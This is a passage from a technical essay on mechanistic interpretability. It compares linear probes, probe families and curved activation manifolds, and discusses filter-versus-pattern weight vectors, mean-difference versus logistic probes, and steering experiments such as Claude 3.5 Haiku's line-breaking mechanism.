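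*Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2023) uses the same mathematics to design an output layer for classifiers that must assign several labels to one input, such as the medical codes for a hospital record. With a constant and k waves as its fixed weights, the layer can produce any combination of up to k labels. For k = 1, each label's weights are a point on our lifted circle, up to scaling. The paper also defines a stricter standard, which requires a combination to stay the same under any noise up to a given size. A probe for three scattered hues might meet the basic standard but have almost no margin.

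Real loops seem to have some of these extra bends. Modell and colleagues show that in Mistral-7B, the months and the days of the week form loops that look circular in the first two principal components but also bend into the third. Their plots don't show how large the higher waves are compared with the noise, which determines how narrow a useful probe can be.

### Comparing a family of probes

A family of probes can read hue at any intensity without extra dimensions. For example, twelve probes can be spaced every 30° around the flat circle, with weight vectors of length one and no constants. Their readings are s·cos(θ − θⱼ), where θⱼ is the hue of probe j. The intensity s multiplies all twelve readings, so it can't change which is largest, and the probe with the largest reading is always the one nearest in hue.

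Half-strength orange, for example, gives 0.5 on the orange probe and 0.43 on the red and yellow probes, so the orange probe has the highest reading. Full-strength red gives 0.87 on the orange probe, so any threshold low enough to accept half-strength orange would also accept red. But red gives 1 on the red probe, so choosing the highest reading correctly identifies it as red. That reading also measures the intensity to within 4 percent, since the nearest probe is never more than 15° away.

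This readout tolerates much more noise than a single threshold. Orange beats red when (w_orange − w_red)·x is positive, and this comparison is itself a linear probe with a threshold of zero. Its boundary lies halfway between the two hues, which gives full-strength orange a margin of sin 15° ≈ 0.26. A single probe on the lifted disk that accepts the same 15° on either side has a margin of 0.025. Halving the range of accepted hues halves the margin for the family of probes but quarters it for the single probe.

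The readout can pick the wrong shade if each probe has its own constant. In their 2022 paper, Grivas and colleagues point out that the scale of the input affects which class wins only when there are constants. Suppose the red probe has a constant of 0.1, perhaps because red was more common in the training data. Orange of strength s then scores s on its own probe and 0.87s + 0.1 on the red one, so the readout mistakes orange for red when s is below about 0.75. The softmax probes that Alain and Bengio introduced have one such constant per class.

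On the lifted disk, a family can even identify pale orange, which no single probe could isolate. Give each shade z₀ a probe with the weights 2z₀ on the first two coordinates and −|z₀|² on the third. Its reading is

s·(2z₀·z − |z₀|²) = s·(|z|² − |z − z₀|²)

For a given input, |z|² is the same for every probe, so the largest reading belongs to the shade closest to the input. At full strength, four such probes give these readings:

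| Input | Pale orange probe | Pure orange probe | Grey probe | Rose probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale orange | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Pure orange | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey | −0.25 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rose | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the correct probe has the largest reading. But the pale orange probe gives its highest reading to *pure* orange, as follows from the argument about averages. A family of probes needs only its weight vectors, not the activations, to be exposed. These four weight vectors lie on a bowl even though the activations lie on a flat disk.

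Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier to tell nine means apart, and it is a family of this kind. They also report that a probe's performance on other pairs of means decays with distance at the rate set by the Gram matrix, a table of dot products. This is consistent with each probe covering the stretch of the curve over which the vectors remain similar.

However, picking the largest reading is a non-linear step, so the family's success doesn't show that orange has its own direction. The family also picks a shade even when the input has nothing to do with colour. Noise then determines the choice, so a researcher needs a separate test for whether colour is present.

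### What it means to isolate a shade

A claim that a probe isolates orange could mean that orange gets the highest reading, that a threshold separates it from everything else, or that the reading measures how strongly orange is present.

Ranking orange first is the easiest task for a linear readout. At equal intensity, it only requires orange to be an exposed point, which is true of every shade when all the vectors have the same length. It is possible even on the flat circle, although the margins there are small and a slightly more intense neighbour can score higher than orange.

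Separating orange by a threshold is what classification accuracy tests, and the result depends on the other colours in the test. Blue is 150° from orange, so on the flat circle a threshold of zero separates the two at any intensity. Separating orange from red and yellow at every intensity takes a lifted or bent manifold, with a margin larger than the noise. (The choice of negative examples also affects which weight vector the probe learns.)

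Measuring the intensity of orange is the hardest if the reading has to be s for orange and 0 for every other shade. No probe can do this on a continuous manifold, because a hue 1° away gives almost the same reading. It is possible for a chosen list of shades if orange's vector is not a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed. If every shade on the list needs a probe of this kind, the lifted disk allows at most three shades. The bent circle with a constant coordinate allows seven, such as seven evenly spaced hues, 51° apart. The reading

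s·(1 + 2·cos d + 2·cos 2d + 2·cos 3d)/7

is then s for the target and exactly zero for the other six.

The intensity of colour as a whole is easier to read than the intensity of orange. This is relevant to the extra condition Olah considered in the Anthropic note, that a feature should be "almost linearly readable". On the lifted disk, a probe with a weight of 1 on the constant coordinate and 0 elsewhere returns the intensity s for every shade. No probe can do this on the flat circle, because its readings always average zero over a full turn.

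## Does the probe's weight vector point along the shade's own direction?

So far we have chosen the weights of our colour probes by hand, but a trained probe learns its weights from examples. Training optimizes the weight vector w only to separate two classes, so a probe for orange can classify every example correctly even if w lies far from orange's ray. Both the negative examples in the contrast set and the way activations vary within each class can turn w away from that ray.

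### What the negative examples do

The simplest trained probe uses the *mean difference*, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, as its weight vector, where μ₁ is the average activation of the orange examples and μ₀ is the average activation of the contrast set. On the flat hue circle, with orange at 30° and every hue at full strength, δ depends on which hues the contrast set contains.

| Contrast set | Direction of w | Angle between w and orange |
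|---|---|---|
| All other hues, evenly spaced | 30° | 0° |
| Red (0°) and yellow (60°) | 30° | 0° |
| Blue (240°) | 45° | 15° |
| Green (120°) | −15° | 45° |
| Yellow (60°) | −45° | 75° |

Evenly spaced negative hues cancel one another, so subtracting their average from orange leaves a vector in orange's own direction. If yellow is the only negative hue, nothing cancels. Orange is at (0.87, 0.50) and yellow is at (0.50, 0.87), so the difference is (0.37, −0.37), which points at −45°. In general, if the only negative hue is at an angle α from the target, the angle between w and the target is 90° − α/2. The closer the two hues are, the more nearly w runs along the circle instead of outwards through the target.

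With w scaled to length one, the orange-against-yellow probe outputs 0.26 for orange and −0.26 for yellow, so a threshold of zero separates them without error at every intensity. But its output follows a cosine curve that peaks at −45°, a magenta-pink that was in neither class. The output is 0.71 for red and 0.26 for blue, exactly the same as for orange. Testing the probe only on orange and yellow would not reveal these responses to other colors.

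On the lifted disk, every shade at full strength has a third coordinate of 1, so subtracting one such shade from another always cancels it. Even the evenly spaced contrast set gives w = (0.87, 0.50, 0), which is 45° from orange's ray through (0.87, 0.50, 1). Text that doesn't mention colour adds nothing to this subspace, so using it as the contrast set puts w exactly on the ray. But as we saw, this probe gives almost as high a reading for red as for orange, and a slightly positive one even for blue. It largely detects colour in general, so the researcher may not want the vector on the ray.

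*Contrastive Projection* (2026) reports that in language models, too, a contrast between two items "rarely lands on a single axis". The paper recommends averaging over several baselines that share the intended contrast so that the unwanted contrasts cancel, as they do with red and yellow in the table. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) distinguishes negatives that lack a concept from negatives that express its opposite. For example, if we contrast texts about heat with texts about cold, both sets concern temperature, so the probe learns which end of the scale a text is on, not whether it mentions temperature.

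### What variation within the classes does

Even if the contrast set is good and δ points along the shade's own direction, most training methods produce a different weight vector, because δ usually isn't the best classifier.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix within each class, which records how much each entry of the activation varies and how the entries vary together. The probe's average output differs between the classes by w·δ, and its variance within each class is wᵀΣw. A good probe makes the difference large compared with the spread, so we maximise

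(w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that Σw must be a multiple of δ, and therefore

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

Linear discriminant analysis and ordinary least-squares regression on the class labels both give a weight vector w in the direction of Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the within-class covariance and δ is the difference between the class means. The least-squares solution satisfies (Σ + kδδᵀ)w = kδ, where k is the product of the two classes' shares of the data. The term kδδᵀw is a multiple of δ, so moving it to the right-hand side leaves Σw equal to a multiple of δ.

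Take an activation with two entries, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between them, and let the classes differ only in the first entry, so that δ = (1, 0). Then

Σ⁻¹δ = (2.78, −2.22) ∝ (1, −0.8)

This vector is about 39° away from δ. The second entry has the same average in both classes, but it gets a large negative weight because the probe can use it to estimate the noise in the first entry and subtract some of that noise. With w = (1, −0.8), the class means are still 1 apart, but the standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to 0.6. For normally distributed activations and classes of equal size, accuracy rises from 69 to 80 percent.

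A ridge penalty rotates w towards δ. It adds a constant λ to each variance, which changes the direction of w to (1 + λ, −0.8). The angle between w and δ is then 22° for λ = 1 and 4° for λ = 10, so a heavily penalised probe points almost along the mean difference.

On the hue circle, the contrast set can itself create the covariance. Suppose the negatives are yellow and blue in equal numbers. These hues are opposite each other, so their average is zero and δ points exactly at orange. But the negative class varies strongly along the yellow-blue line, so the discriminant solution puts little weight on that direction. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.05 in each entry, the solution points at about −30°, a rose hue 60° away from orange.

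| Probe | Orange | Yellow | Blue | Rose (−30°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.00 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.50 |
| Discriminant | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With a threshold halfway between orange and yellow, the mean difference misses 9 percent of the orange examples. The discriminant points away from orange but misses fewer than 0.1 percent of them.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where a signal came from. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two recording channels. The two conditions differ only in the first channel, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight. The classifier's output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared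 with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

They call the weight vector a *filter*, because it extracts a signal and suppresses everything else. The *pattern* shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A brain-computer interface needs a good filter. A surgeon who has to decide where to cut needs the pattern, and could remove the wrong tissue by relying on the filter. For several probes at once, the conversion is

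A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

The columns of W are the filters, the columns of A are the patterns, Σₓ is the covariance of all the recordings, and Σ_ŝ is the covariance of the probes' outputs. With a single probe, Σ_ŝ is just a number, so

a ∝ Σₓw

Each entry of a is then proportional to the covariance between that entry of the activation and the probe's output. In our two-entry example, multiplying (1, −0.8) by Σ gives (0.36, 0), which points along δ again. Σₓ also includes the difference between the classes, but this only adds another multiple of δ. The filter and the pattern point the same way when the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues say that even the first condition is rarely met in brain data. The Manifold Probe makes the same distinction between filter and pattern by fitting separate vectors for reading a manifold and for locating it.

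The conversion corrects for covariance but not for a poor contrast set. It turns the rose-pointing probe back to orange because the average of yellow and blue was a fair baseline. The orange-against-yellow probe stays at −45° because the mean difference in its training data lies in that direction.

In language models, a probe's weight vector can point in a very different direction from its pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the two for 150 logistic probes, trained on 25 tasks at three late layers of two models. The median cosine similarity between weight vector and pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of about 73° and 77°. The patterns and the mean differences had a cosine similarity of 0.99, which is unsurprising because, for a least-squares probe, their agreement follows from the algebra.

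The weights also depended more than the patterns on which questions were used for training. The team trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, so any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions. The median cosine between the two least similar versions of a probe was still only 0.82 for the weights in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

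### Mean difference or logistic regression?

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) applied this argument to language models. They imagined a model that represents truth along one direction, while the statements also vary along a second direction that is not orthogonal to it. Logistic regression then produces a weight vector that is tilted away from the truth direction to reduce the effect of the second feature. If that feature is independent of truth, the difference between the class means still points along the truth direction, and they called using it as a probe mass-mean probing. They still recommended the corrected version, Σ⁻¹δ, for classifying new examples from the same dataset, and proved that logistic regression gives the same direction when both classes have the same covariance and the data are unlimited.

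When there are few examples relative to the layer's width, a flat boundary can almost always separate the classes perfectly, as Cover's formula showed. Without a penalty, the logistic weights then grow without limit, and in theory their direction approaches the one with the widest margin. In image networks, *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that the common training algorithm Adam led to markedly different solutions. Part of a logistic probe's direction may therefore come from the optimiser.

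Marks and Tegmark compared the two kinds of direction causally. They showed Llama-2 models statements about the meanings of Spanish words and asked whether each was true. They added each probe's vector to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model judged a false statement true as confidently as a true one, or the reverse. None of the probes' training data came from these Spanish statements.

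| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Statements about cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| The same plus negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| The same plus negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
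| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference was far more effective, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two were much closer.

Some of the gap may come from the size of the pushes. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false activation gave the same probe output as the average true activation. If the weight vector is at angle α to the mean difference δ, the push is only cos α times as long as δ, and it moves the activation along δ by only cos²α of δ's length, or 7 percent at 75°. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of a bad direction from the effect of a weak push.

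In the last rows, a mean difference trained only on whether text was *likely* changed the smaller model's verdicts considerably, even though probes trained this way classified truth poorly on several other datasets. (On the Spanish statements, likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95.) So a vector can steer a model's verdicts on truth in one test without being a truth direction.

The contrast set mattered for both methods. Adding negated statements to the city data strengthened every push on the smaller model, presumably because it cancelled features that correlate with truth only in affirmative sentences. But Marks and Tegmark could not explain why adding "smaller than" statements to a set of "larger than" ones reduced the effects of the mean difference in that model from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53, while making the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements.

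Later work treats reading and steering as separate tasks. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes a vector perpendicular to the boundary between two classes from the vector along which an activation must move to take the opposite value. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, places the mean difference, the corrected mean difference and logistic regression at different points of a "probe-versus-steer geometry". Its plots for Llama-3.1-8B show why the correction helps with reading. The largest remaining variation in the activations affects the probe's output with the plain mean difference, but not with the other two methods.

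### From the best reader to the best steerer

Rather than compare two fixed vectors, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole series between them:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

When λ is small, the discriminant adjusts strongly for covariance. As λ grows, it approaches the mean difference. λ was measured in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry. In our two-entry example, τ is 1, and λ = τ would leave w 22° from δ.

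They used three models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) and two properties, whether an answer is true and whether a restaurant or shop review is positive. For reading, they measured how often a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one. For steering, they added each vector to the activations and measured how far the model's preference moved towards true answers or positive words. To make the comparison fair, they set the strength of each vector so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. This removes much of the doubt about the size of the push in the earlier experiment.

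Reading worked best near λ = τ, where the score was between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's effect.

The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect), and a vector between the two did 27 to 56 percent better than the mean difference. But these tests used different texts for probing and steering. With matched texts, the advantage of the intermediate vector disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, though the best steering vector still lay closer to δ than the best probe did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. On a third property, whether the model can answer a question at all, the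 probe steered almost as strongly as the mean difference in two of the three models.

This is good evidence that researchers shouldn't reuse a probe for steering without testing it. We can't use it to predict how far a particular logistic probe's weight vector will be from the shade's own direction, because Sadeghi and Becker computed their vectors from the formula instead of training logistic probes.

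Directions built from averages can fail as well. The chain-of-thought team also built a separate direction for each question from the average of the reasoning states that worked when patched and the average of those that did not. These directions raised Llama's accuracy without written reasoning from 46 to 85 percent. Averaging the directions over a task left accuracy at 46 percent, although a single probe per task could tell the states that worked from those that did not on new questions. This was a harsh test, because the intervention turned the state all the way onto the averaged direction, which gave every question in a task the same direction.

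On the hue circle, adding the mean difference (0.37, −0.37) to yellow, the contrast set, produces exactly orange, the target. Adding the same vector to blue produces a slightly more violet blue, so the vector doesn't add orange to every color.

### What the angle between two probes means

Some researchers use the angles between probes to study how a model relates concepts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) argues that a probe's weight vector carries geometric information about how one concept relates to others. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) justifies a similar approach by assuming that a probe's weights approximate one class's average activation minus the average of all the others. This assumption holds if activations vary equally in every direction within the classes, or if the penalty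 on the probe's weights is heavy. Otherwise, the angles can badly misrepresent how the model relates the concepts.

On the hue circle, a probe for orange against blue points at 45°, and a probe for orange against yellow points at −45°. Both probes are for orange, but their cosine similarity is 0. A probe for magenta-pink against evenly spaced hues also points at −45°, so its cosine similarity to the orange-against-yellow probe is 1, even though magenta-pink and orange are 75° apart.

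Covariance can distort the angles just as much. If one concept has the mean difference (1, 0) and another has (0, 1) in the same two correlated entries, the concepts are orthogonal. But their discriminant probes are (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), with a cosine similarity of −0.98, so someone who compared only the weights would conclude that the concepts are opposites.

Comparing patterns and giving every concept the same contrast set is safer, but the angle still depends on which dimensions of the activation we include. Tehenan and colleagues measured how well opposite spatial relations lined up in a Llama-3.2 model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. At layer 24, "above" and "below" scored 0.45 in the full activation space and 0.98 after projection onto a few principal components. The score for "in front" and "behind" rose from 0.11 to 0.995. The projection may have removed irrelevant variation, but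 it may also have removed real differences between the relations.

Comparing probes across models requires similar care because filters and patterns transform differently. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the activations of their three models. A steering vector is a movement in activation space, so the map from model A to model B can be applied to it directly. A probe from model A works only on A's activations, so to use it on model B, they multiplied its weights by the transpose of the map from B to A. This is equivalent to mapping B's activation into A's space and then applying the original probe. For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes, while transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect of the target's own. The probes kept more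 in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by thresholds set in advance. The maps also fitted the test texts less well than the neutral text.

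## Does the model itself compute with directions or with the manifold?

Probe weights, patterns and angles describe activations but don't show how the model uses them. To find that out, researchers have to trace an activation through the components that take it as input, or change the activation and observe the effect on the output. The most complete study of this kind examines how a language model predicts where lines end in text wrapped at a fixed width, as old emails, code comments and court rulings often are.

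In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, the paper that found ringing in probes on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues traced how the model decides when to break a line. One of their test texts has a limit of 50 characters per line, and its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the line has to break first. If the text described tin instead, the line would reach only 46 characters and the word would fit. To decide, the model needs the number of characters so far, the width of earlier lines and the length of a word it has not yet written. But its input is tokens, which carry no character counts, and nothing in that input marks the line width.

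### One probe, 150 probes and a curve

The team rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. The character count therefore looks like a clear example of a feature with its own direction.

But when the team averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a line. Six principal components capture 95 percent of their variance, so the manifold has one dimension and its subspace has about six. The curve is like our bent hue circle, except that it has two ends.

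The team also trained a classifier with 150 classes, which has one weight vector, or probe, per count. Its root-mean-square error was 5 characters. Six components hold 82 percent of the variance of the weight vectors. Each probe responds most strongly to its own count, less to nearby counts, and then slightly more again to counts further away. These rebounds are the side lobes that a narrow peak develops in a low-dimensional subspace. The peaks also widen as the count grows, so the probes separate 20 from 25 more easily than 120 from 125.

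The other 149 probes added little accuracy. If every count from 1 to 150 were equally common, an R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of 5.3 characters. If short counts were more common than long ones, as in text wrapped at many widths, the error would be nearer 4. A single direction therefore predicts the count about as well as all 150 probes together, and no accuracy score could have revealed the curve.

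Gurnee and colleagues started with one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress. In hindsight, some of those probes were trained to predict quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a blend of position and line width. The team made more progress with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. The sceptics could fairly cite this episode, since an almost perfect probe score did not lead the team to the mechanism.

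### Changing the count

Two experiments tested whether the model uses the count curve's subspace. In the first, the team set the activation's component in that subspace to zero at one early layer, and compared this with removing a random subspace of the same dimension. Removing the count subspace seriously hurt predictions only where the next token was a line break. General damage to the activation would have hurt other predictions too.

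The second experiment replaced one count with another:

x ← x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here μ_c is the average activation at count c. The team made this change on the last two tokens of the aluminum text, in three neighbouring early layers, and gave the earlier token a count six lower to keep the two counts consistent. Changing c changed whether the model broke the line, and changing the activation only within the six dimensions was enough to produce this effect.

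The sceptical view is wrong for this property, because a subspace that the team found by sorting activations by count controls the one behaviour that needs the count. The result is less helpful for deciding whether the model computes with a direction or a manifold. For a single text, μ_c − μ₄₂ is an ordinary steering vector. The team compared the six-dimensional swap with a swap of the whole average, but not with a shift along the regression probe's direction alone. If that shift had worked equally well, the other five dimensions would have contributed nothing.

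### How attention compares two curves

Better evidence for the curve comes from the components that read it. The token at the current position holds the count i, while the last line break holds the width k of the line before it. An attention head can compare them, because it scores each earlier token by a dot product:

score = (W_Q·x)·(W_K·y)

Here x is the activation at the current token, y is the activation at the line break, and W_Q and W_K are the head's matrices. Suppose the model encoded i along one direction and k along another. Whatever the matrices, the score would then have the form

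A + B·i + C·k + D·i·k

For a given width, this is linear in i. It can rise or fall as the line of text fills up, but it cannot peak a few characters before the limit.

A flat circle is already enough for a peak. Put count i at the angle i·β and width k at the angle k·β, where β is the angle per character, and let the head's matrices turn the counts forward by ε·β. The score becomes

cos((k − i − ε)·β)

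which is highest when exactly ε characters remain. The same head therefore works for every line width, as long as the widths cover less than a full turn.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. They trained another 150 probes for line width and passed both sets of weight vectors through a head's matrices. The head lined up each count with a slightly larger width, so that it attends to the line break when the current line is almost full. (These plots use weight vectors where the head receives activations, and the two can point in different directions. But the team reports that the average activations have a similar pattern of similarities.)

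A single matrix can shift every point along a curve only for some curves. It works for a curve made of sine and cosine waves, because moving every point forward by an angle ε rotates the pair (cos nθ, sin nθ) by nε, whatever θ is. Most sharply bent curves have no such matrix. The curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku does, at least approximately, and waves explain at most 10 percent less of its variance than the same number of principal components. This is the study's best argument for the manifold view, because it connects the curve's shape to an operation the model performs.

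One head isn't enough to determine how many characters are left, because its output is similar on both sides of its peak. For example, one head produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model has several heads with different offsets, and each one's output varies most over a different range. Each output lies almost on a single line, but their sum traces a curve in two dimensions that spaces all the values evenly. Removing or editing this two-dimensional subspace again affected line breaks.

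### Would one dimension have been enough?

The paper argues that with one dimension, comparing position and width would amount to multiplying the two numbers, which gives no natural threshold. This is slightly too strong. One dimension does rule out a peak, but a head can still compare the two numbers if the activations also have a constant coordinate. It can set B = 1, C = −1 and D = 0, which makes the score i − k, the negative of the number of characters left.

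The paper's other argument, about resolution, is more convincing. If 150 counts are equally spaced along a ray, the last vector has to be 150 times as long as the first. Very long vectors cause trouble in a transformer, and the normalisation steps that bring activations to a standard length would squeeze the large counts together. If no vector may be longer than 1, 150 points on a straight line through the origin can be only 0.013 apart. The bent hue circle has the same maximum vector length but a path of about 13.6, so 150 points on it can be 0.09 apart, almost seven times as far, and it takes more noise to confuse neighbouring counts.

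This also explains why the model needs fewer dimensions to represent the number of characters *remaining*. Only the last few dozen values matter, so the curve can bend less.

### Where one direction takes over

About 90 percent of the way through the network, the model has to combine the room left on the line with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations separately for each amount of room left and for each length of the next word, from 1 to 15 characters. The two sets of averages lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and curve only moderately.

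If we straighten both curves, the activation is (r, l), where r is the number of characters left on the line and l is the length of the next word including its space. The probe w = (−1, 1) returns l − r, and the line should break when this is positive, so one flat boundary is enough for every combination of r and l. In the aluminum text, 8 characters remain. A space and "aluminum" take 9, so the probe returns 1 and the line should break. A space and "tin" take 4, so the probe returns −4 and the word fits.

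The team represented every combination of room left and word length by adding the average for that amount of room to the average for that word length. It found such a boundary among these sums in three dimensions and applied it to real text. A randomly chosen token before a line break scored higher than a randomly chosen other token 91 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.91). Some of the errors arise because the team labelled each example using the word that actually followed, while the model was uncertain which word would come next.

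The model uses curves to compare counts, and arranges the result so that one direction is enough to decide whether to break the line. The evidence for the curves is stronger, because the team edited the count and the characters remaining, but for the final boundary it reports only how well the boundary separates the data. Tracing the features that lead to a line break gave results that support the same account, though the researchers suspect that words of several tokens involve some further complexity.

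Directions also help to build the curve. Each head in the first layer writes almost along a single ray, and adding the rays produces the bend. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. So even for this small task, whether the model computes with directions or with the manifold depends on the step.

### Moving the mean of a distribution

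Sarfati and colleagues compared edits along the curve with edits in a straight line, which the line-breaking study did not do. They moved the small Llama model's predictions from a mean of 300 towards 700 while trying to keep the standard deviation at 100. They steered along the straight and curved paths between average activations described earlier, and also with the weight vectors of their probe family.

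| What the team added | Path | Effect on the predicted spread |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the difference between the two average activations | Straight | Much too wide at a mean of 500 |
| Steps between the averages for successive means | Along the curve | Stays close to 100 |
| A multiple of the difference between two probes' weights | Straight | Also departs from 100 |
| A weight vector that changes gradually along the probe family | Curved | Stays close to 100 for means of about 300 to 500 |

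The wide spread is a real side effect, since someone who wanted to change only the mean would also have made the model less certain. It is less obvious where it comes from. These edits act on the last layer, after which only a rescaling and a linear map produce the model's scores for each number. For a perfect normal distribution with standard deviation 100, the score of the number n is −(n − μ)²/20,000 plus a constant. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives

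−(n − 500)²/20,000 + constant

which is exactly the normal distribution we wanted, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The rescaling could only make it narrower. If the model's predictions were perfectly normal, then, straight-line steering would have no side effect on the spread.

A small flaw in the tails is enough to spoil this. Suppose every number from 0 to 999 scores within 6 of the most likely one. The standard deviation is then 104 at either end of the path, which hardly anyone would notice, but about 197 at the midpoint. The limit of 6 is made up, but the example shows how answers that the model almost never gives can make a curve bend.

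A wide spread isn't necessarily unnatural for the model either. In another experiment, the team switched the list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers. The predicted mean adapted quickly, while the spread first grew and took about 300 more numbers to settle, which is a sensible response to a sudden change. The straight path leaves the curve for a standard deviation of 100, but it may still pass near states the model reaches on its own.

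Mean and spread also do not combine by addition. The team started from the average activation for a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, then added the shift for a new mean and the shift for a new spread. The sum did not match the true average activation for the new pair. By Olah's conditions, mean and spread therefore cannot be two separate features in this model, although they could be two coordinates of a single feature.

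An independent reproduction confirmed most of these findings, including the curved lines, the accurate probes, their local transfer and the side effect of steering in a straight line. Steering along the curve again kept the spread steady, and steering with the probe family did so over part of the range. Adding the shifts for mean and spread worked near the starting point but less well further away.

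The original paper reports that a weight vector estimated from its neighbours is very similar to the one that training finds. In the reproduction the similarity was substantially lower, even with the original code. The weight vectors still changed gradually with the mean, but they were harder to predict than the paper suggests. The reproduction also cast doubt on a finding that the probe family needs more dimensions in deeper layers and then suddenly fewer in the last layer. The sudden drop disappeared with a different training algorithm, so it is at least partly due to how the probes were fitted.

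### Steering between weekdays, letters and ages

Many of the same researchers extended the comparison to other properties in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and people's ages. They averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

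To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points between the two days' averages, either on a straight line or on the curve. To compare the model's answers along the way with its ordinary answers, they fitted a second curve through the probabilities it gives without intervention, then added up how far the steered probabilities were from that curve. The last two columns below show how well distances between activations correlate with distances along this second curve.

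| Task | Straying, straight line | Straying, curve | Correlation, straight distance | Correlation, distance along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

On average, following the curve reduced the straying by a factor of 2.8. It moved the model's answer from Tuesday through Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. Following the straight line tended to make the answer jump to Friday, which the team calls teleportation. Around the midpoint of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

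We can work out what such a jump implies about the shape. If seven days are spaced evenly around a circle and each has a probe along its own vector, the probes give these readings halfway along the straight line from Tuesday to Friday.

| Probe | Flat circle | Circle bent through six dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Wednesday | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| Thursday | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| Friday | 0.05 | 0.42 |

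On the flat circle, the straight line still visits the days in order, but the readings are so weak that anything else in the activation could drown them out. On the bent circle, Wednesday and Thursday never come first. So a flat circle with a linear readout can't explain the jumps, whereas a strongly bent one can. (The real model has further non-linear layers after layer 28, which could also contribute.)

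The teleportation is not evidence of a loop, because seven unrelated directions would produce the same jump. Seven evenly spaced points on this bent circle are all equally far apart, so their distances don't show that Wednesday is next to Tuesday. The model's real weekdays are not equally far apart. The straight-line distances between them have a correlation of 0.89 with the distances between outputs, which is evidence of a loop.

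The smooth transitions are also partly built into the method. The fitted curve passes through the average activation for Wednesday on its way to Friday, and inserting a typical Wednesday activation should make the model output Wednesday. The very high correlations are similarly weak evidence, because both distances add up steps in the same order. Even seven unrelated points would have a correlation close to 1 if the steps were about equal.

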